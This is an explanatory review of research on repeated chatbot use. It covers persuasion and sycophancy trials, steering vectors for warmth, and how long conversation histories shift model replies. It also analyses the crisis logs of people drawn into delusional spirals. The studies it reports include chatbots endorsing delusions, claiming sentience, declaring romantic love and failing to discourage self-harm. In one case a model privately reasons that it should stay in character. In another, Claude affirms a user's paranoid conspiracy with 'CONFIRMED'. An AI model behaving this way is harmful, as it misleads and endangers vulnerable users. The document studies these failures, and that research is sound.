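In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each debated one topic with one chatbot once a week for four weeks. The topic was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model. Participants began each session by writing at least 50 words, and the conversation lasted ten turns. The researchers instructed the chatbots to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, reply in about 100 words and never let the person change the subject.

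In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) asked participants after each session to rate, out of 100, how strongly they still held their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. They report that participants who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so, yet many participants rated the change in their views between 60 and 90.

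These answers seem to conflict. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the second rating as a sense of having been influenced, which doesn't require a lasting change in belief. Someone might also concede a detail, such as the emissions from one kind of farming, and count that as a changed view without giving up their general position. The rating also doesn't show which way a view changed, so a person whose view had hardened could report a large change.

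The stability of people's convictions is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers sorted the ratings into five bands and counted how often people moved from one band to another. One band runs from 60 to 90. If ratings were spread evenly across that band and everyone in it lost 3 points a week, about nine in ten people would still be in the band a week later, but the group's average would have fallen by 9 points by the fourth session. That drop is about the same size as the effect of a typical persuasive conversation in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

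Participants gave their first rating after the first conversation, so the ratings miss any change during it. Everyone in the final sample had all four conversations, and there was no control group without conversations, so we can't tell how their convictions would have changed over the same month without a chatbot.

Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 (29%) remained in the final sample after quality checks. People outside the final sample completed another 1,367 conversations. If some of them left because the debates annoyed them or had already changed their minds, those who remained would look more settled than the original group.

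People who trusted language models more also reported changing their opinions more. The paper's title claims that chatbots can persuade "only" psychologically susceptible people, but this correlation can't establish that. The researchers did not randomly assign trust, and someone who trusts a chatbot may simply be more willing to say that it changed their mind.

Kirk and colleagues collected data that could provide more evidence about opinions. In their month-long trial, half of the participants discussed British policies with a chatbot that argued for the policies, and rated their support before and after each conversation. The researchers also tested the chatbot's influence each week through conversations with participants about moral dilemmas and charitable donations. They left the results on influence for a separate paper. Those results may not show whether repetition strengthens a single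 opinion, because participants chose their policy topics from a list of 25.

One smaller study measured choices instead of opinions. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four speaking avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars represented a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Participants then chose between two versions of each of four products, one with less packaging. After one conversation, people who had talked to an avatar made 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging choices out of four than people who had no conversation, while the text chatbot made no difference.

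A software fault left usable records of the second session for only 142 people. About two months after the first conversation, 287 people (half of the original sample) returned. Before their final conversation, only the beluga group made significantly more low-packaging choices than the control group, by 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.10). The beluga's initial effect was 0.49, but the increase is too small to suggest that the effect built up. Participants could also have had a second conversation in between, so the result doesn't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts.

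### How to set a chatbot's warmth

Researchers know more about how repeated conversations change people's feelings towards the chatbot itself. Much of this evidence comes from the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. To make each chatbot behave consistently throughout, they used a steering vector, which changes a language model's internal activations instead of giving it written instructions.

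A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next piece of text. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was relationship-seeking, for example because it included jokes or claims to have feelings, and the other was distant. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely.

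The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the effect. At +1 the researchers added the full vector, at −1 they subtracted it, and at 0 they left the model unchanged. The model was Llama 3.1, which Meta allows others to download and modify.

This method makes it hard for users to change the chatbot's style. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, the steered model's behaviour shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models with written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points. Without this stability, a participant in a month-long trial who kept asking a cold chatbot to be friendlier could end up with a different treatment from the one they were assigned.

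The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. People who got a warmer chatbot therefore probably got a more agreeable one too.

Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups, so selective dropout is a much smaller problem here than in the Italian experiment.

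### Liking fades while attachment grows

One of the two dose-response curves in the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how people responded as λ increased. Their attachment to the chatbot, their view of it as a friend, their interest in future AI companionship and their ratings of how engaging it was all peaked at λ = +0.5. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at +0.28, fairly close to this peak.

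In the first of 20 sessions, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. A single-session experiment would therefore have overestimated the relationship-seeking chatbots' long-term advantage in engagement nearly threefold.

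The pattern was different for attachment. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Over the month, sadness ratings averaged 6 points higher among those with relationship-seeking chatbots. Ratings rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking ones.

However, most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Perhaps attachment had been growing earlier and people noticed it only as the end approached. Participants may also have understood the question differently once the conversations were over for good. A longer trial could help distinguish between these explanations, because the fourth week would no longer be the last.

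The comparison between emotional and political conversations provides better evidence of growth, because both groups had the same number of sessions and faced the same ending. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had acted on what it told them. Reliance was 7 points higher in the emotional group after the first week and 10 points higher after the fourth. The difference in how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4 to 9 points.

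Participants' behavior also showed attachment. At the end of the month, 44% chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, although this took extra time for no extra pay. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation in the researchers' other trial, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

People again differed in ways the averages don't show. Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend to each person's ratings and found that 45% came to like the chatbot more over time and became sadder about losing it. Another 23% became sadder about losing it while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. This second pattern was about 9 percentage points more common among people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

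These shares are rough because the researchers classified people by the direction of each trend, not its size, so a barely noticeable decline in liking counts the same as a steep one. The rise in sadness just before the end of the trial would also have made people more likely to be classified under the dependency pattern.

### Does repetition make a chatbot seem conscious?

Some of the people in the crisis logs came to see their chatbot as conscious, and the month-long trial measured a milder version of this belief. By the end, participants with relationship-seeking chatbots rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed than those with relationship-avoiding chatbots. Their belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings was also 5 points stronger, although most participants still thought it isn't.

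In the single-conversation trial, the difference in belief that AI really is conscious was 0.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated interactions to change people's beliefs about AI in general. But participants in that trial answered the question a month after their only conversation, whereas those in the daily trial answered right after their last one. If one conversation shifted the belief by 5 points and the effect then faded, the two trials would give much the same results even if the effect didn't grow with repeated conversations.

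The same problem affects the results on interest in future AI companionship. This interest was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots after a month of daily use, but a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. To find out whether repetition matters, researchers would need to compare people who had one conversation with people who had twenty, asking both groups the same question the same length of time after their last session.

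### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

The steering vector mixed warmth with agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tried to isolate the effect of agreement. They randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and analyzed data from 1,364 of them.

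All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone, but they responded differently to people's views. The sycophantic chatbot supported those views. For the neutral chatbot, a second step removed any leftover praise or agreement from each reply. The challenging chatbot had a hidden instruction to point out flaws and contradictions in people's reasoning.

Participants had 12 conversations over three weeks, each with 7 to 20 turns. They chose from 16 topics about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm. Among those assigned to a chatbot, 84% completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

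People in all groups preferred asking friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so it looks more like an effect that levels off quickly than one that builds with every session.

Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot also reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. From this comparison alone, we can't tell whether the sycophantic chatbot reduced satisfaction or the neutral one increased it. The researchers planned the measure in advance but classed it as exploratory.

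The preference for AI advice was one of four main outcomes. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on the other three: how well people felt other humans understood them, how willing they were to admit that they might be wrong, and how highly they rated themselves relative to the average person.

The findings on certainty are the most relevant to delusional spirals. People did not feel significantly more certain of their views after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, and their certainty didn't rise over the three weeks. This is evidence against the idea that every round of agreement makes people surer of themselves. But the trial is a weak test of delusional spirals, in which someone receives agreement about the same belief again and again. Participants could discuss a different decision in each session, and the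 chatbot had no memory of earlier ones.

### Feeling understood rose in one trial and fell in another

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt slightly more understood by the chatbot over time, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. No other measure taken after every session increased. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants felt less understood by the chatbot and less connected to it as the month went on. The decline was about 1.7 points a week, and it was faster with relationship-seeking chatbots.

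The content of the conversations could explain some of this. Everyone in the sycophancy trial discussed a personal decision, while half the participants in the other trial discussed politics. The chatbots also differed. The relationship-seeking versions of Llama claimed to have feelings and experiences, which may have seemed hollow after a few weeks. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o mainly supported what people said about their own lives.

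The measures also differ. Kirk and colleagues used a score that combined how far people felt understood, felt connected to the chatbot and believed it was aware of their thoughts, so the score could fall because people felt less connected, even if they felt just as well understood. No trial has compared all these differences with the same participants and questions, so we can't say which of them matters.

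### Wellbeing hardly changes

The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing at the start and end, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects, so the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a harm or benefit that chatbots caused most users within a month.

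People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. Talking about emotional matters rather than politics left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations.

This doesn't necessarily mean the emotional conversations harmed them. Compared with people in the single-conversation trial, those who had discussed politics every day were slightly better off, and those who had discussed emotional matters were about the same. Perhaps daily political discussion is mildly good for people, but this again compares people across two trials to which they weren't randomly assigned.

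In the sycophancy trial, how people felt in general also did not depend on which chatbot they used. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found little effect of chatbot type in a four-week trial of 981 people, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI and reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

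Participants had some choice in how much they talked to the chatbot, and those who chose to talk more had worse outcomes regardless of their assigned condition. This correlation doesn't show that the extra conversation harmed them.

The randomised result is also limited because it compares different ways of using a chatbot. If four weeks of use made everyone slightly lonelier, whether they typed or talked, the comparison would not show it.

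### Which effects grew with repetition?

Ratings can change over a month for reasons unrelated to the conversations, so the table below shows whether the *difference* between randomly assigned groups grew.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Average difference | How the difference changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is (Kirk and colleagues) | relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding | 7.4 points | shrank from 11 to 4 |
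| Sadness at the end of the week's conversations (Kirk and colleagues) | relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding | 6.0 points | grew slightly |
| Reliance on the chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | emotional and political conversations | 8.6 points | grew from 7 to 10 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts (Kirk and colleagues) | emotional and political conversations | 6.7 points | grew from 4 to 9 |
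| Feeling understood by the chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding | 10.3 points | shrank slightly |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot (Ibrahim and colleagues) | sycophantic and neutral | – | grew slightly |
| Preference for AI advice over human advice (Ibrahim and colleagues) | sycophantic and neutral | 0.37 points out of 7 | appeared early, then lasted |
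| Emotional health (Kirk and colleagues) | relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding | 0.00 standard deviations | measured only at start and end |

Opinions are missing from the table because the Italian experiment had no group without conversations, so its stable convictions can't be compared with anything.

The differences that grew most clearly were between emotional and political conversations, in how much people relied on the chatbot and confided in it. What people talk about may therefore matter as much for long-term use as how warm the chatbot is. The growth was slow, at just under 1 point a week for reliance, and one month is too short to show whether it would level off later.

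### How close do the trials come to the crisis cases?

The table shows estimates of how many messages each participant exchanged with a chatbot in the four larger trials, counting both sides. For Kirk and colleagues, the estimate is based on an assumed 1.3 minutes per turn, as in the British persuasion experiments. For Fang and colleagues, it is the total of more than 300,000 messages divided by the number of participants, assuming the total includes the chatbot's replies.

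| Trial | Duration | Sessions | Length of a session | Messages per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrillo and colleagues | 4 weeks | 4 | 10 turns | 80 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 20 | 5–10 minutes | about 150–310 |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | – | – | just over 300 on average |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 12 | 7–20 turns | 168–480 |

Someone who used all 20 turns in every session of the sycophancy trial exchanged 480 messages, the most that any of these schedules clearly allowed. The median crisis log is 25 times as long, at 12,062 messages, and the largest is about 250 times as long. But the two smallest logs contain 125 and 433 messages, both below the trial's maximum, so the number of messages no longer separates the experiments from the shortest logged crises.

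The daily pace can also be similar. A participant with 480 messages over the 21-day trial averaged 23 a day, compared with 15 for the person with the median log. But that person kept going for more than two years, probably with some much busier periods.

Allan Brooks's case is a more direct comparison, because the 300 hours his lawyers allege also fell within 21 days. At 1.3 minutes per turn, even 12 sessions of 20 turns would take about five hours, so Brooks would have had almost 60 times as much exposure in the same period.

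The trials are also too small to detect rare harms. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm during a conversation, and people used it only for technical problems. With no reports of harm among 1,996 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 665 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, that would be about a million people. This is an upper bound, not an estimate, but some harm may also go unreported, since someone slipping into a delusion may see no reason to press the button.

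Individual conversations in the trials were also short. Ibrahim and colleagues capped each one at 20 turns, or 40 messages, and the next began with an empty history. Nobody in that trial could have built up a context as long as those in the crisis logs, where some single conversations ran past 1,000 messages.

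## How does a long conversation change the chatbot?

A long conversation can change the chatbot's replies as well as the person's beliefs. When researchers gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, more of an earlier conversation to read, it became more likely to support a delusion or declare affection for the user, and less likely to discourage harm.

### Why message 1,000 is a different treatment from message 1

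A language model writes a reply by predicting what text is likely to come next, given everything in its context. Suppose a user writes, "I think I've found a flaw in the theory of relativity." If this is the first message, the model has only that sentence and the developer's instructions, and it will probably explain politely why such a flaw is unlikely. If it is message 1,000, the context also includes hundreds of the user's claims and hundreds of the model's own replies. If those replies called the user a genius, another admiring reply is a more likely continuation than a sudden correction. Someone else who sends the same sentence to the same model in a new conversation will probably still get the sceptical answer.

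Excerpts from the 19 chat logs average about 140 words per message, so a conversation of 1,000 messages would contain roughly 140,000 words, more than most novels. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an app may have to drop or summarise the oldest part of a very long conversation.

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives a glimpse of how they use this text. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with Alibaba's model Qwen3.5 in which a user wanted to travel the world telling people how the chatbot had come into being. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense. But it also treated the conversation as an established romantic fiction and concluded that it should stay in character. It then told the user that this was the mission it was born for. The user saw only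 this reply and not the reasoning.

Part of this history can also carry over to a new chat, either through stored memory or because the user pastes it in. One person in the logs kept pasting in a message to preserve the chatbot's personality, and the chatbot later claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

Over months, the developer may also replace the model. All 11 people whose logs identify models used more than one, with the most-used model accounting for 67% to 96% of each person's labelled messages. In the British persuasion experiments, even two versions of GPT-4o differed in how much they persuaded people.

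### How quickly can context change a model's answers?

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a conversation or a long text, and then asked it again. They call the answers "stated beliefs", a term that leaves open whether a model believes anything.

In one test, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma, or debated whether to fulfil a potentially unsafe request. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had switched sides on 54.7% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%. When GPT-5 instead rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its rating moved an average of 29 points away from its original position.

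The answers to these questions may have been unusually easy to shift. For the unsafe requests, Geng and colleagues chose cases where one model had agreed to help and the other had refused. The opposing arguments came from a language model instructed to argue, while a user in a delusional spiral may never argue with the chatbot. And a model that changes its answer in response to a good argument isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

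The researchers also varied the length of the conversation from two to ten rounds. The models' answers changed mostly in the early rounds, much like people's opinions in short persuasion experiments. But when the models had to choose an action in a task, such as which tool to use, their choices kept shifting as the conversation got longer. Measuring only a model's stated opinions could therefore miss part of the effect of a long conversation.

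Context can change a model's answers even when nobody is arguing with it. After reading long political texts, xAI's Grok 4 changed its answer on 27.2% of political questions, and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Geng and colleagues found that hiding the sentences most closely related to each question had no consistent effect on the size of the shift. So the general slant of a text seems to matter, not just the facts it contains about the question. If conversations work the same way, hundreds of mystical or flattering messages could affect a chatbot's answer on a subject that none of them mentioned.

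Geng and colleagues asked the questions again right after the conversation or reading, so their results don't show whether further conversation would strengthen or reverse the shifts. In a new chat without memory, the shifts would disappear, because the text that caused them would no longer be in the context.

### Replaying real conversations with more history

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long interactions. That month it also described changes, which Moore and colleagues summarise as more empathic replies, references to resources such as crisis hotlines, and human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm.

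DelusionEval is an outside test of how newer models respond in such conversations. The researchers took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 of the 19 people. For each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so the tested model's replies never became part of the conversation.

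With this method, researchers can send the same message to the same model twice, once with a long conversation history and once without, and the first test doesn't affect the second. This comparison would be impossible with a person, because the first test could influence their response to the second.

Researchers tested GPT-5.4 on conversation excerpts, adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. In excerpts where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how 100 extra messages affect each type of reply.

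| Type of reply | Examples | Change with 100 more messages |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-affirming | declaring love or friendship | about 6 points more common |
| Delusional | endorsing a false belief, claiming to be conscious | about 4 points more common |
| Discouraging harm | urging the user not to hurt themselves or others | about 4 points less common |
| Sycophantic | praising the user, calling their ideas historic | no clear change |
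| Facilitating harm | giving advice on self-harm or violence | no clear change |

A longer history usually contains more bad replies for the model to copy, so the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. The changes in the table remain after this adjustment. The model may also respond to things that no label captured, such as pet names or a shared mystical style. The labels are imperfect too, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of copying.

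The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% may not be an effect of the extra messages, because the two figures cover different excerpts. The second leaves out excerpts from near the start of a conversation, which don't have 350 earlier messages. Suppose GPT-5.4 failed in 19% of replies in the early half of the excerpts and 41% in the late half. The overall rate would be 30%, and leaving out the early half would raise it to 41% even if the extra messages had no effect. The researchers also made comparisons using the same set of excerpts throughout, but only for delusional replies and for discouraging violence. The self-harm figures drew on only 40 excerpts from six people, even before any were left out.

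Some of the replies that "failed" may also have been reasonable. The researchers scored every reply in an excerpt, including any replies to messages about something else, which may not have needed a warning.

GPT-5.1, which judged the replies, had agreed with the majority of human readers about 80% of the time on an earlier set of messages. But it read the preceding conversation before judging each reply, so a longer history could have changed its judgments as well as GPT-5.4's replies.

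On the other hand, the test could understate the effect of conversation history, because the researchers favoured excerpts that made sense without the earlier messages. A typical message in the middle of a log probably depends more on what came before it.

We also can't extend these estimates to the longest conversations. The test stopped at 400 extra messages, while the longest conversation in the logs has 5,067. Relationship-affirming replies made up 11% of GPT-5.4's replies without extra history. If they became 6 percentage points more common with every 100 messages, they would reach 100% after about 1,500 messages, so the increase must slow down at some point.

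### Are newer models safer than GPT-4o?

Most of the logged chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. To see whether its successors and rivals behave differently, Moore and colleagues gave the excerpts, without the extra history, to GPT-4o and 15 other models. The table shows how often some of these models gave four kinds of reply. Each column covers only the excerpts chosen for that behaviour.

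| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
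| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

GPT-4o did much better in the test than in the logs, even though it wrote most of the original replies. One reason is that the researchers picked the excerpts because the original replies were bad, and a second attempt will often be less extreme. The original chatbot may also have had stored memory or other instructions that the test left out. So the fair comparison for a newer model is with GPT-4o's test results, not the original replies.

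By that standard, GPT-5.4 is a large improvement on GPT-4o, endorsing a delusion in 1.2% of replies compared with 36.7%. But it still expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of replies. When one user wrote, "I told you originally I would make you feel things", GPT-5.4 agreed that the user had. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense.

Newer models aren't always safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the much newer Grok 4.20 did so more often than either. Larger models weren't consistently safer than smaller ones from the same company, and giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made little difference.

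The choice of model may matter more than the length of the history. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 still discouraged self-harm in 58.9% of replies, almost twice GPT-4o's rate with no extra messages. But the researchers tested long histories only on GPT-5.4, so another model that does well on 20 messages might get worse much faster.

Every model in the test also had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had already led astray. GPT-5.4 might have prevented this by challenging the user's theory at the start. It might also have gone wrong in its own way over several hundred messages, but the test couldn't detect that because the model never read its own replies. The anonymised excerpts may also have let the models recognise the test, because the researchers' software replaced names with invented ones that sometimes included a professional title.

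These results cover only what the chatbots wrote, so we can't use them to estimate how many people a model would harm if it endorsed delusions in 12% of its replies rather than 37%.

### Does the person lead the chatbot, or the chatbot the person?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) report that 28.6% of chatbot messages endorsed delusions, compared with 15.3% of human messages. They used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how a delusional message from either side affects later messages.

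Their statistical model has four paths of influence: from the person to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the person, and from each to their own later messages. For a chatbot message, the formula is:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β₁ × influence from the person + β₂ × influence from the chatbot's own messages

The formula for the person's messages has the same form. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The β values set the strength of each path.

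Each influence builds up and fades, as in the simple model of repeated conversations. A delusional message adds 1 to the total, and a fixed share of the total survives each turn:

new influence = share surviving × (old influence + new delusional messages)

Mehta and colleagues measure how quickly influence fades by its half-life, the number of turns it takes for half of the influence to disappear. The half-life is just under half a turn for the person's influence on the chatbot and about 0.8 turns for the chatbot's influence on the person. Their influence on their own later messages lasts longer, with half-lives of about 2.5 turns for the chatbot and 2.4 for the person.

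The next table uses their average estimates to calculate how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of another. The columns count messages sent by whoever is being influenced.

| Path of influence | Next message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Person to their own messages | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
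| Chatbot to its own messages | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that people influence the chatbot strongly but briefly, whereas the chatbot influences them more weakly but for longer. The evidence that people's influence is stronger is shaky. Its estimated initial strength is twice that of the chatbot's influence (2.57, compared with 1.27), but the formula reduces every influence once before it reaches the next message. By then the two are almost equal, as the table shows. The 2.57 is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval −3.16 to 8.31) because it varied greatly among the 19 people.

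The chatbot's influence on itself is clearer. On average, a chatbot message has an estimated chance of about 7% of endorsing a delusion if no earlier message in the conversation did. After one delusional reply from the chatbot, that chance rises to about 17%. After five in a row it is about 60%, and after a long unbroken run about 81%, even if the person has said nothing delusional. Sycophancy towards the user may therefore be only part of the problem, because a chatbot that stops deferring to the user could still agree with its own earlier replies.

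Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after sending a harmful message. DelusionEval comes close to such a test, but in most cases a different chatbot wrote the harmful messages.

### What a fit to chat logs can't prove

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot influences the person at all by refitting the model without the path from the chatbot to the person. The reduced model fitted the logs much worse, so the chatbot's messages help predict the person's next message even after accounting for the person's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it doesn't prove that one thing causes the other.

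For example, a person might discuss faster-than-light travel one evening and ask for help with a shopping list the next morning. Delusional messages from both sides would cluster in the evening, and each would help predict the next, even if the chatbot's replies had no effect on what the person believed. A manic episode that makes someone write more often and more wildly could produce the same pattern.

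Some of the short-lived influence could come from the labelling. A language model labelled each message after reading the three before it, so a delusional message could have made the model more likely to label the next one delusional too.

The statistical model also resets every influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it can't show whether a delusion carries over from one conversation to the next. Within a conversation, it assumes that a single message has almost no direct effect after ten or fifteen turns. That seems inconsistent with DelusionEval, in which adding messages from much further back changed GPT-5.4's replies. Perhaps most of the influence fades within a few turns while a small part lasts much longer, a pattern that a single half-life can't describe. The effects of persuasion on people's opinions seem to fade in a similar way.

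Researchers can change a conversation's history and see how the chatbot's replies change, so there is experimental evidence that context affects the replies. The evidence about effects on the person comes only from the logs. Mehta and colleagues say that recreating such spirals in an experiment would be highly unethical.

### Do romantic messages keep a conversation going?

A chatbot might also increase a person's exposure by keeping them in the conversation. In their study of the 19 logs, Moore and colleagues used a regression to predict how many messages remained in a conversation after each message. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

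These messages may prolong the conversation, since a person is less likely to close the app when the chatbot has just declared its love. Or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may prompt the chatbot to send them. The logs provide some support for the second explanation. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Moore and colleagues also suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, in which case the length would cause the romantic replies. All three explanations could be true at once, and they would then reinforce one another.

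The regression can't separate these explanations, partly because it compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. Suppose a romantic message is the 900th in a conversation of 1,000, and an ordinary one is the ninth in a conversation of ten. Both are 90% of the way through, but 100 messages follow the romantic one and only one follows the other. In the regression, this would count as evidence that romantic messages go with longer continuations, even though the romantic message can't have caused the 899 messages before it.

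Differences between participants could also explain why some conversations were longer. Some participants had romantic relationships with their chatbots, while others mainly discussed physics or business ideas. If the romantic users were lonelier or had more free time, they might have had longer conversations whatever the chatbot said.

An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that returns affection or one that politely declines it, then letting them talk for as long as they like. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues randomised how warm the chatbot was, but asked everyone to talk for five to ten minutes, so a warmer chatbot could do little to prolong the conversation.

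## Does heavy use cause the harm, or do people in trouble talk more?

Many of the people in the known crisis cases used chatbots heavily, but this alone doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. People may also talk to a chatbot more because they are already unwell, and journalists and lawyers are more likely to take an interest in a breakdown that came after thousands of messages. Usage data and hospital records fit more than one of these explanations, because the people they cover chose how much to talk.

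### Four explanations for the same log

Take an invented man, Finn, who exchanges 10,000 messages with a chatbot in two months and ends up in hospital, convinced that he is a prophet. We could explain the link between his messages and his breakdown in four ways:

- The conversations harmed him. The chatbot kept agreeing with his ideas, and he stayed up all night to hear more.
- His illness made him talk. Mania, a state of extreme energy and excitement, often leaves people sleepless and eager to talk, and a chatbot answers at 4 a.m.
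- Something else caused both. Finn had lost his job and lived alone, which gave him more time to chat and also put him at greater risk.
- Long cases get noticed. Other people had similar breakdowns after fifty messages, but nobody thought to look at their chats.

All four could be true of Finn. He might have started chatting because he was lonely, slept less because of the chats, become manic and then written even more. His family might have found the enormous log and taken it to a lawyer.

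### Signs that the conversations do harm

Chatbots' replies give one reason to suspect that the conversations themselves contribute to harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, all from a single week in December 2025, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the team used language models to read the chats so that no person had to see them. When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what the person already believed, and less often by inventing something false.

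The researchers then sorted about 7,200 of these conversations into groups with similar content. In most groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In one group, users began by suspecting that someone was watching them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, they came to describe a conspiracy of relatives, colleagues and intelligence services, while Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". We would expect this pattern if the conversations were making people worse, but a person whose paranoia was already growing that evening could have produced the same transcript.

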